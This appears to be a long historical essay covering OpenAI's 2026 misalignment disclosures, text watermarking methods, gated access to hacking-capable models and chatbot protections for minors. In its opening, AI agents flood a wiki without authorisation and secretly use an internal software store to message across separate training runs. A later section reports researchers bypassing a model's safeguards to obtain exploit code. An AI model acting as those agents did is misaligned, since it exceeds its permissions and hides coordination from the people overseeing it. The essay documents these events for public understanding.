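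The order of events strongly suggests that OpenAI acted under pressure. It set up its disclosure page after the Hugging Face breach became public. On 4 September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this and promised a disclosure framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. Fifteen American states had also demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

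Pressure therefore explains when OpenAI began to publish, and probably why, but it does not explain everything the company disclosed. Many of the cases had happened inside OpenAI's own training and testing systems, where outsiders would have had little chance of finding them. In one, agents in supposedly separate training runs had used an internal software store as a message board. OpenAI could have published much less and still claimed to be more open than before. It also had something to gain from publishing, since Chen hoped that its approach would inform future standards and regulations, and a company that writes the first procedure has a better chance of influencing them.

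Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models the same summer. It faced much the same pressure and already knew what OpenAI had admitted, so its disclosure is weak evidence that a company would have volunteered such information without a public scandal.

In October the European Commission asked both companies for more details. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission may argue that the breaches show that the companies failed to assess risks properly, even if the breaches happened during research. Such a case could make developers more careful, but companies may publish less if they conclude that their own disclosures led to a fine. Wei and Heim found the same conflict between learning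 and punishment in older industries.

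## Watermarks for AI-generated text, 2011–2026

Anyone who investigates an incident, grades an essay or collects training data may need to know whether an AI model wrote a text. A developer can help by adding a statistical watermark to its model's output. A secret key influences which words the model chooses, leaving a pattern that readers cannot see but a detector with the same key can recognise. Google researchers published such a method for machine translation in 2011, and several groups devised watermarks for language models in 2022 and 2023. In 2026 European law led Anthropic to start marking Claude's text worldwide. Whether the inventions were a multiple discovery depends on how similar two watermarks must be to count as the same invention.

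### Green and red words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would do equally well. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use the choice between them to hide a pattern in the text.

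Before each token, their program uses the previous token, and optionally a secret key, to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. With that setting, when a green token and a red token are equally likely, the green token's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if the red token is 99% likely, its chance falls only to 93%, so the model can still write "Obama" after "Barack".

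The detector does not need the model. It recreates the lists from the text and the key, counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens, and calculates

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

This is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected from someone who does not know the lists. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones. Chance would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. Roughly one in a hundred million unmarked texts would score that high.

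Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging texts with a z above 4, a score that about 3 in 100,000 human texts should exceed. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, they detected 98.4% of marked texts of about 200 tokens this way. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, which worked without a watermark, was only about 95% accurate. But a watermark can only identify text from models that use it, and it works badly where the model has little choice of words, for example when it reproduces memorized text.

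### Watermarks that keep the model's odds

The green list changes how likely each word is, so a strong watermark can make the writing worse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI from the University of Texas, had already announced a method in November 2022 that avoids this. His *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* proposed leaving the probabilities alone and replacing only the random choice of each word. An OpenAI engineer had built a prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal.

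Aaronson explained the rule in an April 2023 interview with Filan (2023). For each candidate token, the key and the preceding few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The program then chooses the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token.

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.8. Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, and "overcast" scores 0.8^(1/0.4), or about 0.57, so the program writes "overcast". After other words the values of r would differ, and "grey" would win 60% of the time. This works because the chance that a token scores below x is x^p. The chance that token i beats all the others is therefore

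∫₀¹ pᵢ x^(p₁ + p₂ + … − 1) dx = pᵢ

since the probabilities add up to 1. The detector looks for unusually high values of r. They average 0.5 in human text, but 0.67 wherever the program chose between two equally likely tokens.

The same key, context and probabilities always produce the same token, so someone who compares many responses might notice the repetition. Christ, Gunn and Zamir solved this weakness in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (May 2023). Their method lets the model write normally until its choices contain enough randomness, then uses that stretch of text together with the key to choose the tokens that follow. Two responses are extremely unlikely to begin with the same random stretch. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, nobody without the key can tell marked from unmarked output, however many prompts they try. In July 2023, *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks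 for Language Models*, by Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues at Stanford, added another method that preserves the model's probabilities.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens according to their usual probabilities, and scores that depend on the key and the preceding tokens decide which candidates win each round. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind tried this on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in how users rated the answers.

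### Google's translations in 2011

Google's translation software learned partly from pairs of web pages in different languages, but machines had translated many of those pages. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) estimated that about half of the Tagalog–English material they had collected came from translation tools. Google's systems risked learning from their own mistakes, so the researchers wanted to recognise Google's translations and leave them out of the training data.

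For each sentence, Google's system produced 100 alternative translations. A secret function turned every sequence of three to five words into 0s and 1s, and the system favoured good translations with many 1s. Ordinary text should produce about as many 0s as 1s, so the detector tested whether a document had too many 1s. This is essentially the green-list test with γ at 0.5. The main difference is that Google's system chose between complete sentences, while later watermarks influence each token as the model writes it. Google also accepted a false alarm rate of 5%, which is tolerable for discarding training data but too high for accusing students of cheating.

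The later groups seem to have made little use of the 2011 paper. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cited it in the June 2023 version of their paper, but listed it among "rule-based" methods that rearrange grammar or swap synonyms. They probably would not have described it that way if they had started from it. Christ and colleagues discussed watermarks from 2001 but left out the 2011 paper. There is no evidence that Aaronson knew of it, and he called himself a newcomer to AI safety. SynthID came from the same parent company thirteen years later, so its designers could have learned of the earlier method, but this does not show that they did. As with Mendel's paper, other people probably rediscovered the main idea of the 2011 paper without using it.

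### From Aaronson's lecture to the Maryland paper

It is harder to tell whether the Maryland group worked independently of Aaronson. Its paper cites his lecture and appeared two months after it. ChatGPT came out in between and made cheating a public worry, so a second group could easily have taken up the problem on its own. No public draft shows whether the group started before the lecture.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote that the details of Aaronson's method were not yet available. They described it as biasing the model's output, but it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The mistake suggests that they designed the green list without knowing his rule. But he had already said in public that a secret key could influence the choice of tokens and that a detector could add up a score over short sequences, which would have been enough to prompt their work.

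The green list also has a precursor in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material. In 2017 Tina Fang, Martin Jaggi and Katerina Argyraki divided a language model's vocabulary at random and let the model choose only from the part that encoded the next piece of a secret message. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss this work, and their simplest watermark likewise bars half the vocabulary at each step.

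Christ and colleagues plainly knew of both predecessors, so their work is a case of diffusion. They borrowed their definition of a language model from the Maryland paper and compared their guarantee with Aaronson's. Their important addition was the requirement that nobody should be able to detect the watermark, which probably came from cryptography. One of them, Or Zamir, had co-written a 2022 paper on hiding undetectable backdoors in AI models, which Aaronson praised in his lecture.

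Credit has gone to both Aaronson and the Maryland group. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) credits Aaronson with proposing the solution. Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to favor someone who had worked for a competitor, traces the family of methods it uses to him. The Maryland paper won an Outstanding Paper award in 2023 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Aaronson has the best claim to have first announced a watermark for modern language models, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues have the best claim to have first published one in enough detail for others to use.

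### When two watermarks are the same invention

As with the steam engine, the verdict changes with the description of the invention.

| Description | First documented | Later arrival | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret pattern that identifies machine-written text | Google, 2011 | Aaronson, 2022 | Probably a multiple |
| A secret influence on each token, used to identify a language model's text | Aaronson, 2022 | Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023 | Uncertain, because they knew of his lecture |
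| The same, without changing the model's odds | Aaronson, 2022 | Christ and colleagues, 2023 | Diffusion with a new method |
| Choosing the token with the highest r^(1/p) to mark text | Aaronson, 2022 | None known | Singleton |

Mathematics does not settle which description is right. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) notes that once the key and the probabilities are fixed, Aaronson's rule determines the next token, while the green list still leaves it to chance. But *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) fits both designs into one framework, in which the detector gives each token a number (0 or 1 for a green list) and checks whether the numbers look as they would in unmarked text.

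An alternative test, whether one invention would have left people with little need for the other, is too broad by itself. Aaronson noted that OpenAI could also identify its text by storing everything its models write in a database, although this would endanger users' privacy. Such a database might make a watermark unnecessary, but it is clearly a different invention.

A better rule is to count two safeguards as the same invention if they share a basic mechanism and differ only in ways that do not matter to the people who rely on them. Aaronson's method and the green list both use a key to influence the choice of tokens, and either would satisfy a teacher who wants to check an essay. For the teacher, they are the same invention, and without Aaronson it might have arrived only two months later. A developer may see it differently. Christ and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to make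 its best model worse on purpose, and the green list changes the model's output in a way that can lower its quality. If the safeguard is a watermark that companies would willingly adopt, Aaronson's idea is a separate invention, and there is weaker evidence that someone else would soon have had it.

The 2011 method works in much the same way, but it was built to protect Google's training data. It is therefore a clearer precedent for the technique than for its use as a safeguard.

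### Marking rules in China, Europe and California

China adopted rules on synthetic content, or "deep synthesis", in November 2022, days before ChatGPT's launch. They required providers to add marks to what their systems generate and visible labels to content that might mislead the public. More detailed rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of synthetic content, including text, and hidden labels in a file's metadata that identify the provider. They encourage watermarks in the content itself but do not require them. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about synthetic content.

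The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes. Legislators later added a duty for providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. That duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. Users have a narrower duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally covers only text published to inform the public about certain matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

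The Chinese and European duties probably began separately. China's grew out of its controls on online content, and its regulators published a draft in January 2022, well before European legislators began to debate chatbots. But China's rules were public by the time the Europeans wrote theirs, so the Europeans may have learned from them. California's transparency law is less independent. Legislators postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, an unusual date for an American law, almost certainly to match Europe's start date. Like the watermarking promise in the White House commitments of 2023, the law covers images, audio and video but not text.

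Law mattered more to the use of text watermarks than to their invention. In 2022, Aaronson hoped that they would become an industry standard. He later reported in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed his method, partly because the company feared that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor. A rule that binds every company reduces this risk. Anthropic says it marks Claude's text to comply with the AI Act, and about 190 organisations, including other major developers, have signed the European code of practice on marking.

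Anthropic's use of a version of SynthID-Text is an openly acknowledged case of diffusion. The company marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed marks on the newest Claude models and on some as old as Claude Opus 3.

Some users worry that watermarks will make human writing look AI-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a company that uses Claude only to tidy up a press release could leave an AI watermark in it. Anthropic replies that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it chooses too few words to leave much of a mark. A translation by Claude does carry a watermark, even if a person had all the ideas, because Claude chooses every word. A positive result therefore shows that Claude probably processed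 a text, but doesn't prove that Claude wrote it.

### Editing and outside checks

A watermark can survive much more editing in a long text than in a short one. If an editor who does not know the lists changes 50 tokens in the text with 140 green tokens out of 200, each change can affect two positions, because every token also determines the lists for the next one. In the worst case, 100 positions now have only a 50% chance of being green, which leaves about 120 green tokens and a z of 2.8, too low to flag. If the editor changes the same proportion of a 1,000-token text, about 600 green tokens remain and z is 6.3.

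Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this on texts of about 200 tokens. When up to 10% of the words were edited, the chance that a marked text would score higher than an unmarked one fell by only one percentage point. Editing 30% damaged the watermark much more, but also made the text read far less naturally. Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it. At GPT-4's prices at the time, the attack they analysed would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to about $960.

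The evidence is less exact for the watermarks now in use. Anthropic said in August 2026 that light editing probably would not remove Claude's watermark completely but that a full rewrite would. It now warns that its detector may also miss paraphrased or translated text, or text mixed with other writing. It gives no figures for how much editing the watermark can withstand.

Outsiders struggle even to confirm that the watermark is there. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect it without the key. It asked Claude to write a number and then choose one of four words, to see whether the digits influenced the choice. A published test found no effect in ten configurations. A redesigned version found a large effect in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said it had marked, and little effect in two models it had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often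 for some numbers than others, which could have distorted the result. An unmarked model from another developer also showed an effect of about the same size.

Desyatirikov therefore called the audit inconclusive, although one of the two unmarked Claude models showed a similar effect after Anthropic began marking it. The direct way to check is to use Anthropic's own detector, which in December 2026 was open only to selected businesses and approved groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

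## Restricted access to models with strong hacking skills, 2026

In 2026 several AI companies limited access to some of their most capable models, much as Anthropic opens its watermark detector only to approved users. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to the criminals who exploit them, and both groups may make the same request. The companies therefore began to check who was asking, and gave vetted users either a stronger model than the public could have or the same model with fewer refusals.

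The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Through it, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. OpenAI had launched a programme for vetted users two months earlier, though the two companies restricted different things.

### OpenAI's programme came first

The earliest public sign of the programme is OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a post of 10 December that promised "tiered access" for customers working on cyberdefence. Reuters' *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) covered the plan within a day, so the date does not depend on OpenAI's own website. Eight days after the first post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) invited security professionals with a record of responsibly reporting flaws to express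 interest in a pilot. The post describes the pilot both as running and as still in development, so it is unclear whether anyone had access that month. OpenAI launched the full programme on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. They would have had to start about nine weeks before that date to precede OpenAI's launch, and about seventeen weeks before it to precede OpenAI's first announcement. Anthropic may have planned Glasswing privately for longer, but no public document shows this.

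| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI | Promises tiered access for defenders |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | Launches Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Announces Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less, to vetted users |
| 7 May | OpenAI | Begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
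| 2 June | Anthropic | Adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 21 July | Google DeepMind | Limits Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Opens three tiers of access to applicants |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |

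The day after Glasswing's launch, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called it "a departure from how proprietary frontier models have been released so far". This is fair if it refers to Anthropic keeping its best general-purpose model from the public altogether. OpenAI had sold its own new model to ordinary customers and relaxed some of the blocks for people it had vetted. But Anthropic did not originate the general practice of giving vetted defenders more help than everyone else.

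Google had limited access to a security model even earlier. *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025) introduced the model in April 2025, and SecurityWeek reported that Google would offer it free to selected researchers, professionals, institutions and charities for testing and feedback. Companies often test experimental products this way. Without evidence that Google restricted access because the model was dangerous, Sec-Gemini is at most a precursor to the 2026 restrictions.

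The July restriction is a clearer case, because Google DeepMind (2026) said it wanted to give defenders a head start. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had published no selection criteria or general release date. Google has since launched the Fairwind Program, which gives a newer model to a trusted group of customers, government agencies and security companies (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

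### What vetted users can do

By May OpenAI had three levels of access, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard blocks. Vetted users had fewer blocks, so they could analyse malicious software or check that a repair worked, but the model would still refuse to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised simulated attacks. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

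Anthropic adopted a similar division in June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Classifiers check Fable's conversations for requests that involve hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has no hacking blocks, but Anthropic keeps both models' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

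Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | 75 | Two weeks |
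| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own attack-testing team has to prove that the company has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Applicants must also secure their accounts, since a thief who took over a vetted account would get the same access. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is available in all three tiers.

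Both companies have widened access. In April OpenAI said it was extending its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, partly by automating identity checks. Anthropic at first added organisations itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures of roughly 50 and 150 organisations, about 200 in total, while Axios counted more than 200 companies and governments.

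In August Anthropic began offering a product in which Claude Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The product is much harder to misuse than the model itself because customers cannot give Mythos other instructions.

Anthropic released Fable to the public surprisingly soon. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. A week later it released Fable and called the safeguards "robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since Anthropic considered the model too disruptive for the public.

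Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so the safeguards must have been well advanced when Anthropic said they did not exist. The testers found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour), although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

### What American officials asked for

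Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview with American officials when it announced Glasswing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft of President Trump's executive order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to a powerful model, though some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, also provides for developers and the government to choose trusted partners together. Both companies were already selecting such partners, and Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed the order's approach. The government therefore probably took the idea from the companies.

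Ten days later the government went much further. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic replied that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the researchers had only got the model to answer requests within that margin. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the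 Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could check the result themselves.

On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. The government now helps Anthropic review every application for the Specialized tier.

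### New skills at several companies

The companies had good reason to act within a few months of one another. OpenAI tests its models with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November. In a February 2026 post quoted by SQ Magazine, Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's scale.

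Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on real software and found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

These results show rapid progress at both companies. They do not show that the models were equally good, because prepared challenges and real software are different tests. Anthropic's June comparison gave several developers' models the same task, but the flaws were easy to find. Anthropic expected many other companies to need six to twelve months to produce models like Mythos.

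Both companies therefore faced the same pressure, but it was probably stronger at Anthropic. OpenAI thought it could sell its model safely with some blocks, so it restricted permissions. Anthropic restricted the whole model because it thought nobody could yet sell it safely. OpenAI also had a rule ready in its Preparedness Framework, which already graded hacking skills, and by December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model might reach "high".

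### How much the companies copied

Anthropic could have read OpenAI's announcements before April. Both companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI said it was working with other developers on best practices. But Glasswing shows little sign of copying, since Anthropic chose its partners whereas OpenAI let people apply. Limiting a dangerous tool to trusted users is also a natural solution, so launching two months apart is weak evidence that one company copied the other.

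OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Glasswing, which was probably too soon to have planned and trained a new version in response. It had also promised vetted users "more permissive models" in December. But Glasswing may have influenced the timing and the wording. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to anyone trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Glasswing, although it does not name Anthropic.

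After that the two programmes became more alike. OpenAI's May preview for defenders of critical infrastructure resembled Glasswing, and in June Anthropic announced plans for a "trusted access program", a phrase OpenAI had used since December. The companies could have chosen such an ordinary phrase separately, and Anthropic had already mentioned its Cyber Verification Program in April. But by June each company could study months of the other's experience, so some borrowing is likely.

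Google knew about Glasswing because it was a launch partner. Its July restriction is the most likely case of diffusion, although its new model would have given it a reason to act anyway.

Some commentators trace the practice to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and there is a little evidence for this besides the resemblance. OpenAI still lists "iterative deployment" among its principles, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. But neither company mentioned GPT-2 when it launched its programme.

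Responsible disclosure, the computer security practice that OpenAI had cited for GPT-2, is a more convincing source. It fits Mythos much better than it fit GPT-2, because software makers can fix the flaws that Mythos finds. Anthropic followed the practice with those flaws, and it described Glasswing as a period for repairs before similar models became widely available.

### Whether scarcity sells

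Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* pointed out that restricted access also lets the companies make money from their riskiest models while they consider selling shares to the public. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

The companies give other reasons. Anthropic says it wanted to give defenders time and always meant to widen access. OpenAI says it wants to reach as many legitimate defenders as possible and to choose them by objective criteria. The developer Simon Willison, who works for neither company, found Anthropic's reason credible on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

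Prices provide some evidence against a purely commercial motive. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so it does not charge extra for exclusivity. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants. But free use can attract future customers, and Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview after the free use at two and a half times that of Mythos 5.

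A shortage of computing power may also have made restriction easier to accept. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. A company that cannot serve everyone gives up less revenue by starting with 50 organisations. Anthropic has not given the shortage as a reason for Glasswing.

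## Protections for minors using chatbots, 2025–2026

Anthropic and OpenAI check who their users are before giving them models with strong hacking skills, and new capabilities explain much of the rush to restrict such tools. In 2025 chatbot companies also began to check how old their users were. Between March 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, announced parental controls, age checks or limits on what under-18s could do. The pressure to protect minors came mainly from lawsuits, regulators and legislators, which leave dated documents that make the order of events unusually easy to trace.

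The protections chatbot companies adopted for minors had precedents on other online services. From 2011 South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and in 2022 Instagram gave parents tools to supervise their teenagers. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* mentions time and content limits on YouTube and Roblox. YouTube was also estimating its users' ages before ChatGPT did, hence the title of Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). All the chatbot companies could draw on this common source, but that doesn't explain why they did so when they did, or why they chose different protections.

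### What each company built

Character.AI launched Parental Insights, a weekly report for parents, on 25 March 2025. According to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), it shows how long their child spends on the service each day, which characters the child talks to most and for how long. It does not include the conversations. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) points out that the teenager has to sign up and enter a parent's email address, so the parents with the most reason to worry may never receive a report.

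OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls that take effect once a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts. ChatGPT then reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent role play. The parent can also set quiet hours and turn off voice, memory or image generation. If software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

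Age prediction covers teenagers whose parents have not linked accounts. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's age and the user's active hours, patterns of use and stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that adults can correct a mistake by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

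Such mistakes could be common even with a good system. If 10% of a million users are minors and the system classifies 90% of each group correctly, it will find 90,000 minors but also treat 90,000 adults as minors.

Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block a teenager's private chats with AI characters and see which topics the teenager discussed. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but teenagers could still use its general assistant.

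Character.AI went furthest. Fortune (2025) reported that it would phase out "open-ended" chats for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, the company planned to examine users' conversations and linked social media accounts to find minors who had lied about their age.

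| | OpenAI | Character.AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What parents can do | Change settings, set quiet hours, receive alerts | Read a weekly report on use | Block characters, see topics |
| Open-ended chat for under-18s | Yes, with content limits | No, since November 2025 | Characters suspended in January 2026, general assistant still available |

The three companies' versions are similar only in outline. All three give parents some information without showing them the chats, but that is an obvious compromise between safety and privacy. The versions share no unusual detail that would suggest copying.

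### The order of events

| Date | Pressure | Company response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | A family's wrongful-death suit against Character.AI | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and stricter filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Further suits against Character.AI | Character.AI says parental controls are in development |
| 30 January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 243 | |
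| 25 March | | Character.AI launches Parental Insights |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | |
| 26 August | News breaks of the Raine family's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls "soon" |
| 2 September | | OpenAI promises them within a month |
| 10–11 September | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies; California's legislature passes SB 243 | |
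| 16 September | | OpenAI announces age prediction |
| 29 September | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 | |
| 17 October | | Meta announces parental controls |
| 29 October | | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors |
| 20 January 2026 | | OpenAI begins to use age prediction |

The attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their states, were reacting to internal Meta documents that allowed its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". They sent their letter to Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI's maker and ten others. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) quotes the letter's closing warning, "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". PPC Land reports that in the same month, Texas began investigating Meta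 and Character.AI, and Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas.

The Federal Trade Commission (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from users' attention. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing the companies of breaking the law.

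OpenAI announced a plan for age prediction six days after the date on those orders. A company can write a plan in six days, so the orders may have prompted it. But Adam Raine's father also testified to a Senate subcommittee on the day of the announcement, and his family had asked for age verification in its lawsuit three weeks earlier. These pressures came too close together to tell from the dates which of them led to the plan.

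The link between the FTC and Character.AI's ban is a little firmer. PPC Land reports that companies had 45 days from receiving the orders to reply. If Character.AI received its order on 10 September, its reply was due on 25 October, four days before it announced the ban. The company also cited questions from regulators as a reason.

### Whether Character.AI led the way

Character.AI has encouraged the view that it leads the industry. Its announcement of the ban called the steps "more conservative than our peers", Gizmodo reported, and its chief executive told CNBC he hoped they would raise the bar for everybody else (eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*).

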